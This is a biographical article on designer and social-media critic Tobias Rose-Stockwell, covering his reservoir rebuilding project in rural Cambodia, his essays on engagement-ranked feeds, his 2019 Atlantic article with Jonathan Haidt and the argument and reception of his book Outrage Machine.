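# Tobias Rose-Stockwell: from humanitarian work in Cambodia to technology criticism

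## Rebuilding a reservoir in Cambodia, 2004 to 2010

Tobias Rose-Stockwell is an American designer, writer and critic of social media. In the 2000s he led the rebuilding of an irrigation reservoir in rural Cambodia. He then worked in technology and wrote essays about social media. He published an article in The Atlantic with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in 2019 and a book, *Outrage Machine*, in 2023. Since then, his public work has also covered artificial intelligence.

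### The request

In 2004 Rose-Stockwell, a 24-year-old art graduate from California's Napa Valley, was backpacking through Southeast Asia. Near Siem Reap, the Cambodian town beside the temples of Angkor, five Buddhist monks took him and a friend, Tracey Rolls, into the countryside by motorbike. In Balang commune, a group of farming villages, about 30 community leaders and a dozen more monks met the two travellers and asked for help restoring a broken earthen dam. Carolyn Younger told the story in a 2008 article for the Napa Valley Register, which the blog KhmerNZ reposted. Rose-Stockwell told her he had the feeling that no outsider had ever come before.

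According to Engineers Without Borders' *Project Update* (2007), the monks of Wat Trach, the local temple, came up with the idea of repairing the dam and worked with the government's hydrology ministry on a first design. Rose-Stockwell founded Human Translation, a US nonprofit, to fund and run the work, and it brought in the New York chapter of Engineers Without Borders, an organisation of volunteer engineers.

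Money came in slowly at first. Rose-Stockwell sold prints and sketches of people he had met in Thailand and Cambodia, put essays and photographs on a website, and wrote dozens of grant applications that got no response. He then thought the whole job would cost $25,000. His father's blog post *Skypeing Tobias* (2006) puts the total raised by that December at about $25,000, but by then the estimated cost had more than doubled.

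### An embankment with no outlet

The Trau Kod reservoir (also spelt Trav Kod) lies behind an earthen embankment about 600 metres long. It stores rainy-season water, which canals carry to the rice fields. In the rainy season of 2000, part of the embankment washed out, and thousands of people lost their irrigation.

Three volunteers from the New York chapter spent November 2006 on a site assessment. They interviewed village elders, a couple of families, a passing oxcart driver and an older man who lived behind the embankment, but their accounts differed. Engineers Without Borders (2006) reported that forced labourers had "likely" built the dam under the Khmer Rouge, the communist regime that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. The *Project Update* of the following March stated this without the "likely". The date fits the national pattern, as The Cambodia Daily cites an inventory from the mid-1990s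 in which 79 per cent of Cambodian irrigation projects dated from those years. The regime had little competent engineering and relied almost entirely on slave labour, often with disastrous results.

The dam at Trau Kod had failed three or four times since its construction, and each time volunteers from the villages had rebuilt it. It always failed the same way. The reservoir filled faster than it could drain, and water ran over the crest and cut away the soil on the far side. The engineers' test borings supported this account, because they brought up a lot of strong, dense clay. The lack of a controlled outlet for floodwater was a bigger problem than the dam's material.

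A water gate, a concrete structure with movable gates, would supply one. An operator closes the gates to store water and opens them to release it before it reaches the crest. Yin Sovann, the ministry official behind the first design, took the engineers to see a smaller water gate he had recently built elsewhere.

The site had to be cleared of mines before anyone could build, because government troops and the Khmer Rouge had fought in the region as late as 1998. Rose-Stockwell applied to the Cambodian Mine Action Centre, the national clearance agency, whose crews took four months to clear the western embankment alone. Around the canals they advanced 60 feet a day, and by mid-2008 they had found and detonated 24 anti-personnel and seven anti-tank mines there. The American engineers had arrived believing the site was already safe. On their first day they noticed spent rifle casings, realized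 they had walked out of the cleared zone, and tiptoed back to the oxcart track.

They had brought little equipment and improvised the rest. A machine shop in Siem Reap made them a hand auger, and they used rice screens as soil sieves. People had told them of past flooding on the dry side of the dam, so they wanted to measure how fast water passed through the ground. For this they built a permeameter from a large dustbin, plastic tubing and a valve. A permeameter feeds water into a borehole so that the tester can time how quickly the soil absorbs it.

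A rumour nearly ended the project that same month. The engineers heard that the Asian Development Bank had already begun work on the same scheme, and by the father's account they first wanted to leave it to the bank, which had plenty of money. Rose-Stockwell went to Phnom Penh to find out whether the story was true, and the volunteers carried on.

Rose-Stockwell did not think the work needed foreign engineers. "We could have done it exclusively with Cambodian engineers," he told Younger. He had started that way, but found the language barrier too high and wanted to take part and learn. The foreign volunteers provided free design work, but their design team worked mostly from New York, so much of the daily burden on site fell to Cambodian staff.

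### Construction

The engineers' plan of March 2007 was to repair the surviving embankment, then repair the canals, and finally close the breach with a concrete gate. Local farmers would do most of the labour in exchange for rice, and a Cambodian contractor would do only the hardest part. This arrangement was meant partly to save money and partly to give the villagers a sense that the dam belonged to them.

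The main construction season opened on 1 November 2007. The dry season lasts only about five months, so the team started while the river was still at its highest and had to get a bulldozer across it. Narith, who directed much of the earthwork, proposed a temporary crossing over a concrete culvert. Engineers Without Borders' *Forbes Rides Again* also credits him with keeping the embankment repair on schedule. Soil packs firmly only within a narrow range of moisture, and in November the ground was still too wet, so Narith had it dug out and spread to dry before it was rolled.

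The project required one household to move. Met Sin, an elderly farmer, had lived on or beside the embankment all his life, but the engineers thought it unsafe for him and his wife to stay. The district government obtained a letter with his thumbprint agreeing to the move, and village chiefs promised to collect rice as compensation. The crew built a new earth platform, took his house apart and rebuilt it there. The engineers, who wanted him to go, call the process long and at times frustrating, and theirs is the only account of how he came to agree. He stayed in the neighbourhood. Rose-Stockwell's father met him near the reservoir in June 2008, when Met Sin was shaping timber under a tree.

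Ong Chanda, the Cambodian engineering coordinator, oversaw the concrete work on the water gate, which was finished in the first half of 2008, almost two months early. By then villagers were planting grass on the embankment's bare slopes to keep rain from washing the soil away. Human Translation and HRND, a partner group that included monks, gave each village its own stretch, and the villagers covered nearly half of the main embankment in one day. By early July they had covered more than 90 per cent.

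The dam had always failed by overtopping, so the most important design choice was how much water the gate could pass, and the engineers had to compromise on it. They first sized the gate for a 100-year storm, one with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any given year. This required a labyrinth spillway, whose zigzag crest lets more water over in the same width, but it cost too much. Engineers Without Borders' *Impact Assessment*, a series of 2008 blog posts, records that the team adapted an existing design instead and returned to its flood calculations to see how much water the old southern canals could carry off.

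The last obstacle was a one-star general in the Cambodian army who had bought the land just below the reservoir and did not want the stream to run through it. After several rounds of negotiation, the team agreed to turn the new channel back to the old stream bed as soon as possible. This left a sharp bend, which moving water tends to erode. The engineers called it a temporary solution until they could widen the channel and armour its bank in the next dry season. Villagers dug the channel by hand because the ground was too soft for machines.

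On 20 October 2008 Engineers Without Borders (2008) reported that the reservoir was partly full. The opening ceremony followed within days and drew over 600 people. The deputy provincial governor arrived late, put aside his prepared speech and talked for half an hour. He promised a road and publicly asked Rose-Stockwell to build a secondary school. The Phnom Penh Post carried an article by Erica Goldberg the next day. She published a longer article on the project on 5 December, which Engineers Without Borders' *Impact Assessment* (2008) announced under the heading "Angkorian reservoir revived". The dam dates from the 1970s, according to the engineers' own interviews, although "Angkorian" suggests a medieval origin. Some of the canals are centuries old, according to Younger.

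### What it cost and whom it served

The estimated cost rose from $25,000 to $67,000 by 2006, then doubled again to over $130,000 a year later. Rose-Stockwell had taken years to raise the first $30,000. In 2007, the mezzo-soprano Meghan Scheibal organised a concert and auction in the Napa Valley, where guests pledged $90,000 in what he remembered as three minutes. Dick Grace, a winery owner, opened the bidding with $10,000 and then bid another $10,000, and people at every table then raised their paddles. The engineers wrote that they could not have completed the project without that night's donors.

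A second auction, on 17 August 2008, was for clean water, sanitation, health and education. *Fund Raiser for Human Translation* (2008), also by Rose-Stockwell's father, reports that it drew pledges of nearly $85,000 and that Grace was again the first to raise a paddle. It describes Grace as a mentor who had given nothing in the early years, while he waited to see whether Rose-Stockwell was serious.

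By then, besides building a dam, Human Translation supplied inexpensive water filters to clusters of households and worked with the local hospital on a treatment for scabies, a skin infestation that had led to serious secondary infections among hundreds of children. Its staff carried the medicine from village to village. It also ran literacy classes at Wat Trach for people of various ages, and later helped families dig fish ponds. WBEZ's *Global Activism-Human Translation Project*, a summary of a Chicago public radio segment, reports that the programme included eight villages.

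Sources differ on the reservoir's size and how many people it serves. Younger gives 50 hectares and "nearly 10,000" men, women and children. *Skypeing Tobias* gives 5,000 or more villagers. *Trau Kod Dam* (2009), an article about the project in the journal Structural Engineering International, gives 65 hectares of stored water and over 3,200 farmers with restored irrigation. These figures may measure different things, since 3,200 farmers could well belong to households totalling 10,000 people, and a reservoir's area changes with its water level. The journal's figures are the safest to repeat because the article appeared after the work was complete and states what was counted.

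None of them measures whether rice harvests increased, which was the result the engineers cared about most. In 2007 the team had obtained a baseline from the district government, several years of harvest figures for Balang. These showed yields below the Cambodian average, which was itself well below the average for Asia. At the end of 2008 the team was still working out how to assess the effects, and the abstract of *Trau Kod Dam* mentions restored irrigation but not larger harvests.

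### Leaks and the handover

In 2009, water was leaking through the embankment. The team had sunk monitoring wells, perforated pipes that show the water level inside the bank, and eventually had twelve of them in four rows. The readings held steady for some months, but Engineers Without Borders judged that the leaks could not go on indefinitely and planned to plug them with bentonite, a clay that swells to as much as 16 times its volume when wet. Hardly anyone in Cambodia used bentonite. The engineers found a supplier in Thailand but realized that the villagers could not easily order the clay themselves when the next leak appeared.

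The villagers were due to take over the whole structure. From the start the engineers had wanted an elected water users' group to run the gate, inspect the bank and share out the water fairly. An experienced Dutch-named adviser on Cambodian infrastructure, Ab Koster, had told them and Rose-Stockwell in 2007 to build on an existing community body, rely on trusted local leaders, avoid cash and keep it simple. Something like that began to happen during the grassing, when leaders came forward and villagers formed work groups. Other matters were beyond a users' group. Land merchants from Siem Reap were buying plots inside the reservoir basin in 2007, for instance, and the engineers told a community meeting that such questions were for the community to settle. (The meeting was almost entirely in Khmer. The engineer who wrote it up admits that he and Rose-Stockwell mostly tried to look interested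 and laugh at the right moments.)

In 2009 the engineers were bringing senior members of the group into repairs and inspections, and wanted to work alongside them for a long period before leaving. How the group managed alone is unknown. The latest description of the reservoir is in *Met Sin at theTrav Kod Reservoir* (2010), in which Rose-Stockwell's father recalls a visit in 2009. The reservoir was full, and ox carts loaded with rice straw were crossing the water gate. Met Sin's wife showed the visitors a plastic-lined pond where she was raising catfish, a project of Human Translation and a local organisation called Community Translation. The father says he was proud, but a full reservoir is easy to recognise, and it shows that the dam held through at least its first year despite leaks.

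### The Dalai Lama event and the "six years"

Short biographies of Rose-Stockwell repeatedly mention an "award from the Dalai Lama", but "recognition at an event with the Dalai Lama" would be more exact. The event was Unsung Heroes of Compassion, a luncheon in San Francisco on 26 April 2009 that recognised 49 people from 13 countries, with the Dalai Lama as guest of honour. The nonprofit Wisdom in Action ran it (Amistad International, *Dalai Lama Honors 49 heroes of compassion*, 2009). Dick Grace, who had bid at the Napa auctions, chaired both the event and the nonprofit's board. *Tobias Meets the Dalai Lama* (2009), the father's account, confirms that Rose-Stockwell was one of the 49, for his work with Human Translation. The hosts read out a description of each honouree's project, and the Dalai Lama gave Rose-Stockwell a silk scarf.

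The other phrase, "six years in Cambodia", overstates the time Rose-Stockwell spent in the country, although he did work on the project for about six years, counting from his first visit in 2004. By his father's account, he spent part of the first three years in the United States, where he earned his living by coding websites and saved the donations for the dam. His stays in Cambodia seem to have grown longer once construction started. He was on site in November 2007, and when Younger interviewed him in the summer of 2008, she described him as home on a short visit.

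## From web design to essays on social media, 2010 to 2019

Rose-Stockwell majored in art and minored in psychology at Allegheny College in Pennsylvania. He supported himself during his years in Cambodia with the web coding mentioned in *Skypeing Tobias*. Little is recorded about his design career after that. Biographies call him a designer and technologist but name no design employer or product he worked on.

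The most specific of them is an undated one from his publisher, Hachette's *Tobias Rose-Stockwell*. According to it, he advised local news outlets and the directors of Gannett, one of the largest American news organisations, on digital strategy, and gave guest lectures at Stanford University on social enterprise design and technology ventures. getAbstract's *How We Broke Democracy*, a summary of an essay he wrote in 2016, adds "entrepreneur" but names no company. In a podcast interview, The Unmistakable Creative's *How Tech Amplifies Discontent, Disrupts Democracy* (2023), he said he knew many people who had joined social media companies early and designed their algorithms, and that he did not think they had meant any harm. His own writing is the best evidence of what he did in this decade.

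### How a feed chooses

The essays are mostly about how social media platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. Engagement means actions such as clicking, liking, commenting on or sharing a post, which the platform counts. Software called a ranking algorithm decides which posts a user sees and in what order. It uses the user's past behavior to estimate how likely they are to engage with each new post, and puts the likeliest ones at the top. Platforms sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer.

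People engage with things they would not choose to see more of, and software that tracks where they look will show them more of those things. In Denizen's *Taming the Outrage Machine with Tobias Rose-Stockwell*, another podcast interview, he compared this engagement to drivers slowing down to look at a car crash.

Virality is the rapid spread of a post as people who see it share it with others. Shares count as engagement, so the ranking algorithm shows a widely shared post to more people, some of whom share it too.

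### "How We Broke Democracy"

This essay appeared on Medium in 2016, just after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. The news site Quartz also ran it, as *Facebook and filter bubbles how the internet enabled us to break democracy*. Rose-Stockwell had gone to college in a part of Pennsylvania that had swung to Trump, and posts from his friends there seemed to come from a different country. Dozens of his Facebook friends were cutting each other off. He blamed this on the way people now got their information, rather than on Trump, the media elite or the far right.

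He argued that for much of the twentieth century Americans got their news from three television networks and a limited number of newspapers and radio stations. This was close to a monopoly and left little room for unusual opinions, but journalists competed to check the same facts. Facebook's News Feed replaced this shared news with a selection for each user. By his figures, 62 per cent of Americans got news through social media. People already prefer information that agrees with them, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias, and an algorithm that learns from their likes shows them more of that information. The internet activist Eli Pariser had called the result a filter bubble.

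Rose-Stockwell thought this did two kinds of damage. People have no feel for the difference between thousands and millions, so members of an online group can think they are a majority when they are a tiny fraction of the country. They also lose contact with anyone outside the group. He relied on the psychologist Gordon Allport's contact hypothesis, that prejudice falls when people of different backgrounds spend time together. Without contact, he thought, people stop empathising, and without agreed facts they cannot reach the compromises he considered the basis of democracy.

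He based his main remedy on an American broadcasting law of 1927, which required stations that gave airtime to one candidate to offer the same to the others. Because Facebook knew how long each user spent on each source, it could make room for opposing and moderate views in the feeds of people who read only partisan material. He also wanted Facebook to rank verified sources higher, flag fake news and explain how its algorithm chose what to show. Users could help by reading the other side's news and not unfriending people who disagreed with them.

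The argument is weakest where it moves from contact to news feeds. According to the essay, contact works when it is extended and both sides benefit, but seeing an opponent's article in a feed meets neither condition. Rose-Stockwell later doubted this part of the argument. In a reference note to *How to design better social media* (2018), an essay he reposted in January 2025, he cites research by Chris Bail suggesting that regular exposure to opposing views may add to polarisation. He calls this a "strong refutation" of the idea that filter bubbles cause polarisation, and suggests making strongly partisan content less prominent instead. This undercuts the main remedy he proposed in 2016. The note could date from 2018 or from the repost, since he said in the original that he would update the text from time to time.

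### From diagnosis to design

The Human Journey lists another essay, "This Is How Your Fear and Outrage Are Being Sold for Profit", with a date in April 2024, but the essay is older than that. *How to design better social media* includes it in its reading list as a previous article in the same series, so it probably came out in 2018 or earlier. According to its subtitle, the essay tells the story of how one metric, presumably engagement, changed the way readers see the world.

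The 2018 essay is the most practical of the series. It first ran on Medium and on Quartz, where it was titled *Facebook's problems can be solved with design*. Rose-Stockwell had spent a year talking to academics, designers and technologists and collecting changes that platforms could test. He proposed that platforms prompt people to reconsider hurtful posts, measure unhealthy content better, show less of it by default, and let users control their own feeds.

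The prompt is based on ratings from a diverse group of people, who score a sample of posts from toxic to healthy. Toxic means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make a reader likely to leave the discussion. He took this definition from Perspective, a Google tool whose earliest version he called fairly flawed. The platform trains software on the ratings to recognise toxic posts. When a user writes one, a message offers a chance to pause, review and undo it. The essay is inconsistent about whether the message appears just before or just after posting. Another version would make a private reply the default, because people argue under more pressure when a crowd is watching. In both versions the user still decides what to send.

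Angry posts spread further than others, so Rose-Stockwell wanted the ranking algorithm to demote them in proportion, as platforms already did with spam. Doing this by default takes the decision away from the user. He acknowledged the objection that this is censorship and called it a huge issue, but he answered that feeds were never neutral, because a secret algorithm already buries some voices and promotes others to keep people engaged. That is a good argument for opening up the algorithm but a weaker one for demoting outrage, since someone still has to decide which outrage is unhealthy, and he acknowledged that movements such as #MeToo had grown out of outrage on social media. His fourth proposal avoids some of this difficulty. He pointed to Gobo, an MIT Media Lab project that let people filter their own feeds by politics, rudeness or virality.

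### The Atlantic article

It is unclear how Rose-Stockwell came to write with Jonathan Haidt. The 2018 essay had already proposed identifying outraged posts with a dictionary of moral words that Haidt and Jesse Graham had developed. Hachette's biography also calls Rose-Stockwell a strategic adviser to OpenMind, Haidt's organisation for reducing polarisation. It names Quartz and Medium among his outlets but not The Atlantic, so it may well predate their joint article.

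*The Dark Psychology of Social Networks* (Haidt and Rose-Stockwell, 2019), published in the magazine's December 2019 issue, began with a thought experiment. Suppose that one day in the early twenty-first century, God doubled the gravitational constant for fun. Buildings would collapse and birds would fall from the sky, because everything had developed under the old value. Haidt and Rose-Stockwell asked whether social media had done something similar to American democracy.

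The constant they had in mind was the speed at which anger travels. James Madison, a framer of the US Constitution, feared faction, meaning partisanship strong enough to make people hate each other and forget the common good. He thought the country's size would help, because a divisive leader might inflame one state but could hardly reach the rest. The Constitution also included mechanisms to slow decisions and let passions cool. If outrage can spread across the country instantly, the country's size no longer offers that protection.

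They blamed the way social media turns conversation into public performance, not connection itself. Someone who is always angry becomes tiresome in private, but anger can raise a person's standing in front of an audience. They borrowed the term "moral grandstanding" from the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke for moral talk used to gain prestige. Each speaker tries to outdo the last, so accusations escalate and nuance disappears. The psychologist Molly Crockett added that little holds people back because they cannot see the face of the person they are condemning and have no time to cool off.

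In this account, the early networks had no means of spreading outrage until they made a few small changes. In 2009 Facebook added the Like button, which gave each post a public score, and then an algorithm that ranked posts by predicted engagement. Twitter added the Retweet button the same year. Until then, users had to copy and paste a tweet to pass it on, which took a few seconds of thought. Facebook gave its smartphone users a Share button in 2012. Chris Wetherell, one of the engineers who built the Retweet button, later regretted it. He told BuzzFeed that as he watched the first Twitter mobs, he thought, "We might have just handed a 4-year-old a loaded weapon." By 2013 sites such as Upworthy were testing dozens of headlines per story to find the one that drew the most clicks, and other media copied them.

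The sequence is plausible, but the timing cannot show how much of the anger the buttons caused. Haidt and Rose-Stockwell conceded that the press had stirred up division since Madison's day, and that political scientists traced part of the current outrage to cable television and talk radio. They called social media an accelerant, a more modest claim than their comparison to doubled gravity suggests. Their other worry, that young people take in so much new information that they miss the tested ideas of earlier generations, has less support because it rests on an imagined measurement of old and new information that nobody had made.

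They suggested reforms of three kinds:

- Platforms could hide the counts of likes and shares, so that posting would be less of a popularity contest. Some were already trying this.
- They could verify the identity of anyone who wanted to reach a large audience, while still allowing anonymous posts. An independent nonprofit could do the checking to protect people in countries that punish dissent.
- They could put back some of the friction that the buttons had removed, for example with a message asking, "Are you sure you want to post this?"

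The last of these is the prompt from the 2018 essay. Haidt and Rose-Stockwell wrote that it had already helped Instagram users rethink hurtful messages.

### The 20 per cent figure

Both the 2018 essay and the Atlantic article rely on a 2017 study by William Brady and other researchers at New York University. The researchers measured the reach of about half a million tweets and found that each moral-emotional word was associated with an average 20 per cent increase in virality. Moral-emotional words, such as "disgrace", express both a moral judgement and a feeling. If the increases compound, a tweet with three such words spreads about 73 per cent further than one with none.

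The Atlantic article uses the phrase "moral or emotional", which is looser than the 2018 essay's "moral and emotional" and would include any cheerful word. Rose-Stockwell's figure for the boost has also varied. He told The Unmistakable Creative that it was 17 per cent, which would make the three-word tweet spread about 60 per cent further. His example was a driver tweeting about being stuck in traffic. A tweet that only states the fact gets average engagement, but one that calls the traffic a disgrace and blames the mayor gets more, so the driver learns to write that way.

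The tweet counts cannot establish all of this. In the tweets, moral-emotional words and sharing go together, but people may use such words mostly about events that would have spread anyway. Showing that the words cause the sharing would require varying the wording while holding the rest constant. The counts also do not show that writers change their style in response. Brady's research also found that these tweets travel mainly among people who already share the writer's politics, which the Quartz version of the 2018 essay mentioned and the Atlantic article left out. Rose-Stockwell suggested telling users this before they posted, in case they wanted to reach the other side. The finding complicates the comparison with Madison's fire, since outrage that crosses the whole country may still stay within one party.

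The article's second statistic comes from a Pew Research Center study in which Facebook posts expressing "indignant disagreement" got nearly twice as much engagement as other posts. This is weaker support because the study was about how members of Congress communicate with the public, and its findings may not apply to ordinary users.

### Influence on Congress, Haidt and the platforms

A copy of the joint article, printed on 19 March 2021, is among the US House of Representatives' documents for a hearing on 25 March. It was therefore available to lawmakers, although it is unclear whether any of them used it. Haidt cited the article in *Why the Past 10 Years of American Life Have Been Uniquely Stupid* (The Atlantic, 2022) for the point that users had become better at performing and at managing a personal brand, which does little to deepen friendships. He then argued that this had created the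 conditions for the viral features of 2009.

Rose-Stockwell's biographies credit him with a more practical kind of influence. According to Hachette Book Group's *About the Author*, his research "has been cited in the adoption of key interventions" against toxicity and polarisation at leading platforms. The podcast Keen On America's version reads "major interventions". Neither names the platforms, the interventions or where his research was cited. In a January 2025 note on *How to design better social media*, he says that several of the essay's ideas inspired tools at LinkedIn, Meta and Instagram, but he gives no evidence. A brief search found no independent confirmation.

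The prompt is the most likely candidate, because several platforms adopted it. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, who all worked for Twitter at the time, list versions at Instagram, Nextdoor, YouTube, Wikipedia, Pinterest and TikTok, and describe Twitter's own test. For six weeks in early 2021, software looked for offensive replies in English from 219,052 users. Half of these users, chosen at random, saw a message before such a reply went out and could edit it, delete it or send it anyway.

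Users who saw prompts sent 69 per cent of the flagged replies unchanged, revised 22 per cent and cancelled 9 per cent. Only about a third of the revisions were less offensive than the original, and a few were worse. Over the whole test, these users sent 6.4 per cent fewer offensive replies than the others, an average of 5.8 each instead of 6.2. Their total number of replies did not fall measurably. Rose-Stockwell had expected all his proposals to reduce engagement somewhat in the short term, so he was too pessimistic on this point. The prompts became less effective as people saw more of them.

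So the idea works modestly, but that doesn't show it originated with Rose-Stockwell. Katsaros and colleagues cite Brady and Crockett but not him. They also cite older, similar work, such as a 2011 study of posts that Facebook users regretted writing in the heat of the moment, and a 2012 website that asked people to consider other points of view before they posted. Nextdoor announced its prompt in September 2019, about a year after his essay, so its designers could have read it, but they could equally have started from the research he was reading.

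## The argument and reception of Outrage Machine, 2023 to 2025

Legacy Lit, an imprint of Hachette, published *Outrage Machine* in the United States on 11 July 2023. In her New Statesman review, *The age of digital outrage*, Sophie McBain (2023) wrote that the success of the 2016 Medium essay had inspired the book, Rose-Stockwell's first. In his foreword, Haidt credits Rose-Stockwell with helping him understand the part technological design plays in the trends he studies.

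Piatkus released the British edition the same day, according to Hachette UK's *Outrage Machine* (2023). The bookseller Adlibris' listing, *Outrage Machine* (2025), shows another British edition, dated 10 July 2025. It weighs 326 grams and has 416 pages, so it is probably a paperback.

### From the share button to the news

The argument starts with the public counts, ranked feeds and one-click sharing of 2009 to 2012, which the Atlantic article had blamed. Rose-Stockwell told Denizen that the designers had sensible reasons for these features. Ranking was meant to stop users from missing important posts, and a like was an easy, pleasant thing to give a friend.

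Rose-Stockwell explains the pull of like counts through the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments, in which animals were put in a box with a button that released food. When the food came unpredictably, the animals pressed the button obsessively, and slot machines exploit the same habit in people. People who post online don't know how many likes they will get either, so they post again and try to work out what gets the most.

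Ranking then favours whatever provokes people. Rose-Stockwell bases this on a 2018 post by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, which showed engagement rising steeply as posts approached the limit of what the company's rules allowed. Facebook said it would start demoting such posts, and Rose-Stockwell credits Zuckerberg for that. One-click sharing spreads provocative posts further. By his estimate, a single viral post can reach more people in a day than a network news broadcast did a generation ago, although the network might have spent weeks checking its story.

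In *Targeted* (2023), an interview by Michael Bluhm published with the Human Rights Foundation, Rose-Stockwell said that journalists now treat a viral post as a story in itself because they know it will draw readers. As a result, a grievance that mattered to a tiny group online reaches people who have never opened Twitter.

The book uses an imaginary man called Bob to show how outrage spreads through what Rose-Stockwell calls a trigger chain. Bob thinks a woman has jumped the queue at a supermarket. They shout at each other until she explains that she had only gone to replace some cracked eggs, and he apologises. But someone has filmed the quarrel and posts only the shouting. Viewers see a man abusing a woman, or a Democrat abusing a Republican, and attach the clip to whatever social trend already worries them. Others react to those reactions, until people are arguing about something that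 has little to do with Bob. Gizmodo's *The Trigger Chain* (2023) reproduces Rose-Stockwell's drawing of a trigger chain.

In the last step, people lose a common account of events. He told HRF that democracies need disagreement about what events mean, but also need citizens to have some agreement about what happened and some trust in elections and each other. Without these, citizens can't easily tell when someone is breaking democratic rules, or organise to stop it.

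Rose-Stockwell insists that the platforms built this system unintentionally. That is easier to accept for 2012 than for later years. He says himself that research inside Facebook and Twitter showed ways to reduce the harm at some cost to profits, so a company that knew this and left its feed unchanged did so by choice. Kirkus Reviews (2023) summarizes the book in harsher terms than his own, describing companies that quickly saw there was money in promoting extremism.

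Rose-Stockwell doesn't want to abolish outrage. He sees democracy as a kind of outrage machine too. People notice a problem, get angry, organise and elect someone to fix it, and if the problem persists they elect someone else. This works only if the anger is about something real and has time to cool before it shapes law, as Madison wanted.

### The dark valley

Much of the book is history. Rose-Stockwell thinks social media is the latest in a series of technologies that disrupted society before society learned to manage them. He calls the period of disruption the "dark valley". He told Publishers Weekly that people widely adopt a powerful technology while its harms are still invisible, that a moral panic comes at the bottom of the valley, and that people eventually emerge better off than before.

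Rose-Stockwell's earliest case is the printing press. The Catholic Church welcomed it and used it to print indulgences, slips of paper sold as remission for sins. Printers looking for money then found that Martin Luther's ninety-five theses against the practice also sold. Rose-Stockwell compares the theses to a Twitter thread and blames the press for a century of civil war in Europe. He greatly overstates its role, since rulers fought those wars over territory and power as well as doctrine.

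His account of American newspapers explains more, because it includes a way out of the valley. Before 1833 most papers were expensive party propaganda. That year Benjamin Day began selling a New York paper for a penny and made his money from advertisers, who wanted as many readers as possible. He printed stories about gruesome crimes, and his imitators and rivals made stories up. One false report, that animals had escaped from the zoo, sent armed men into the streets.

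But readers who had been fooled could buy a different paper the next week, and rival papers exposed each other's lies. Steam presses also cost so much to run that publishers needed readers from every party, which gave them a reason to tone down their politics. Over about 70 years the less reliable papers died out and reporting became a profession. Rose-Stockwell argues that this correction barely works online, where a site can publish lies for a month and disappear.

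Rose-Stockwell's most detailed example is radio, which brought strangers' voices into the living room for the first time. In the 1930s Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest, was one of the most popular broadcasters. On Sundays he explained economics, attacked the Ku Klux Klan, gave advice about life and claimed to millions of households that Jews were secretly plotting to take over the government. Listeners posted him money to keep the programme going. He also broadcast a translated Nazi speech. All of this was legal. Rose-Stockwell says the government ended it by declaring the airwaves public property, requiring broadcasters to hold licences and refusing Coughlin one. He considers this one of the origins of the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator.

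The chronology is more complicated, because Congress had brought the airwaves under public control in 1927 and created the commission in 1934, but Coughlin stayed on the air until 1940. The broadcasters' own trade association did much to remove him in 1939, when it restricted controversial speakers from buying airtime. The history still supports Rose-Stockwell's claim that someone always decides what a mass medium carries.

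Television comes last. In 1987 the Federal Communications Commission repealed the Fairness Doctrine, which had required broadcasters to cover political issues fairly. Rush Limbaugh on radio and then Fox News showed that strongly partisan opinion could make a lot of money. By this account, the shared news of the three networks was already breaking up more than 20 years before the Like button.

The pattern is suggestive but can't predict much, because it doesn't show how long a valley lasts and its examples are technologies that societies did learn to live with. Rose-Stockwell's confidence in recovery also varies. He told Publishers Weekly that "eventually we come out the other side", whereas *Can Social Media Be Tamed?* (2024), a review in the Christian magazine *Plough*, reports his warning that recovery is not inevitable. He told Denizen that harm from new media is unavoidable, so his modest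 practical aim is to make each valley shallower and shorter.

### What he wants changed

Rose-Stockwell's main advice to readers is to use regret to decide what to cut, since people often feel they have wasted an hour spent on social media. He recommends reading less news and getting most of it from agencies such as AP and Reuters, which publish little opinion. He also advises readers to remember that heavy coverage doesn't make a story important, to check claims before passing them on, and to look for the values behind an opponent's argument.

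He wants platforms to slow information down. A book that friends recommend to each other over months is viral too, and he has no objection to that. Fast virality worries him because it favours posts that are emotional, lack context and are often false. His example of a useful brake is WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook, which cut the number of chats to which a user could forward a message at once from about 250 to five. (He connects this with the ethnic violence in Myanmar, but WhatsApp first introduced the limit of five in India in 2018, after rumours had led to mob killings.)

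In the book, Rose-Stockwell also calls for ranking algorithms that outsiders can inspect, proof that every user is a real person, and platform constitutions that users can amend. His model is Wikipedia, where volunteers have to give sources and can challenge each other's work. He saw Community Notes as a start. The feature lets users of X, formerly Twitter, add corrections to posts, including those by X's owner, Elon Musk.

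Rose-Stockwell argues for government regulation because a platform that slows sharing on its own may lose users to one that doesn't, as he thinks WhatsApp could to Telegram. He wants the government to regulate design, such as how many people a user can reach at once, but opposes rules on content. He would also reform Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Jenny Stefanotti, who interviewed him for Denizen, put more hope in competition and in letting users move easily between networks. He doubted that this would work, because new networks tend to attract people of one political view.

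The distinction between regulating design and regulating content is hard to maintain. In Rose-Stockwell's radio story, the government silenced a man for what he said, which is clearly content regulation. Making platforms liable for false or harmful posts would also give them a strong reason to remove individual posts, although he expects them to redesign their systems instead.

### Cambodia in the book

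According to Plough, the reservoir project is one of two hopeful personal stories that open and close the book. In McBain's summary, Rose-Stockwell emailed his friends about the villagers, they forwarded the message, and strangers wrote to ask how they could help. The experience got him interested in using the internet to promote empathy. After returning to California in 2009, he befriended people who shared that interest, including a founder of the petition site Change.org and the group behind *Kony 2012*, a viral film about a Ugandan warlord. McBain found it unclear what Rose-Stockwell did in these efforts or what his job was.

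Plough's reviewer credits social media with helping to rebuild the dam, but the forwarded email of the mid-2000s had no Like button or ranking algorithm. It was closer to the slow virality that Rose-Stockwell approves of. It also raised money slowly, and the pledges that made construction possible came from people gathered at the Napa Valley auction. In McBain's summary, Rose-Stockwell was 22 at the start and spent seven years in Cambodia, whereas the 2008 newspaper profile gave his starting age as 24.

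### Reviews and endorsements

The unsigned review in *Publishers Weekly* is the most favourable. The reviewer called the book "masterful", thought its history improved on earlier treatments of the subject, and found its suggestions sensible.

Another review, which opens "Any citizen of the social internet knows the feeling", is probably by Laura Miller, whose "How to Short-Circuit the Outrage Machine" appeared in Slate on 18 July 2023, a week after the book came out. The review's tone also fits, as it praises Rose-Stockwell for staying calm about a subject that usually produces sermons or despair, and the lines from Slate that the publisher quotes commend his "settled, authoritative distance". Those lines also call some of his emoji-covered graphics helpful and unintentionally funny.

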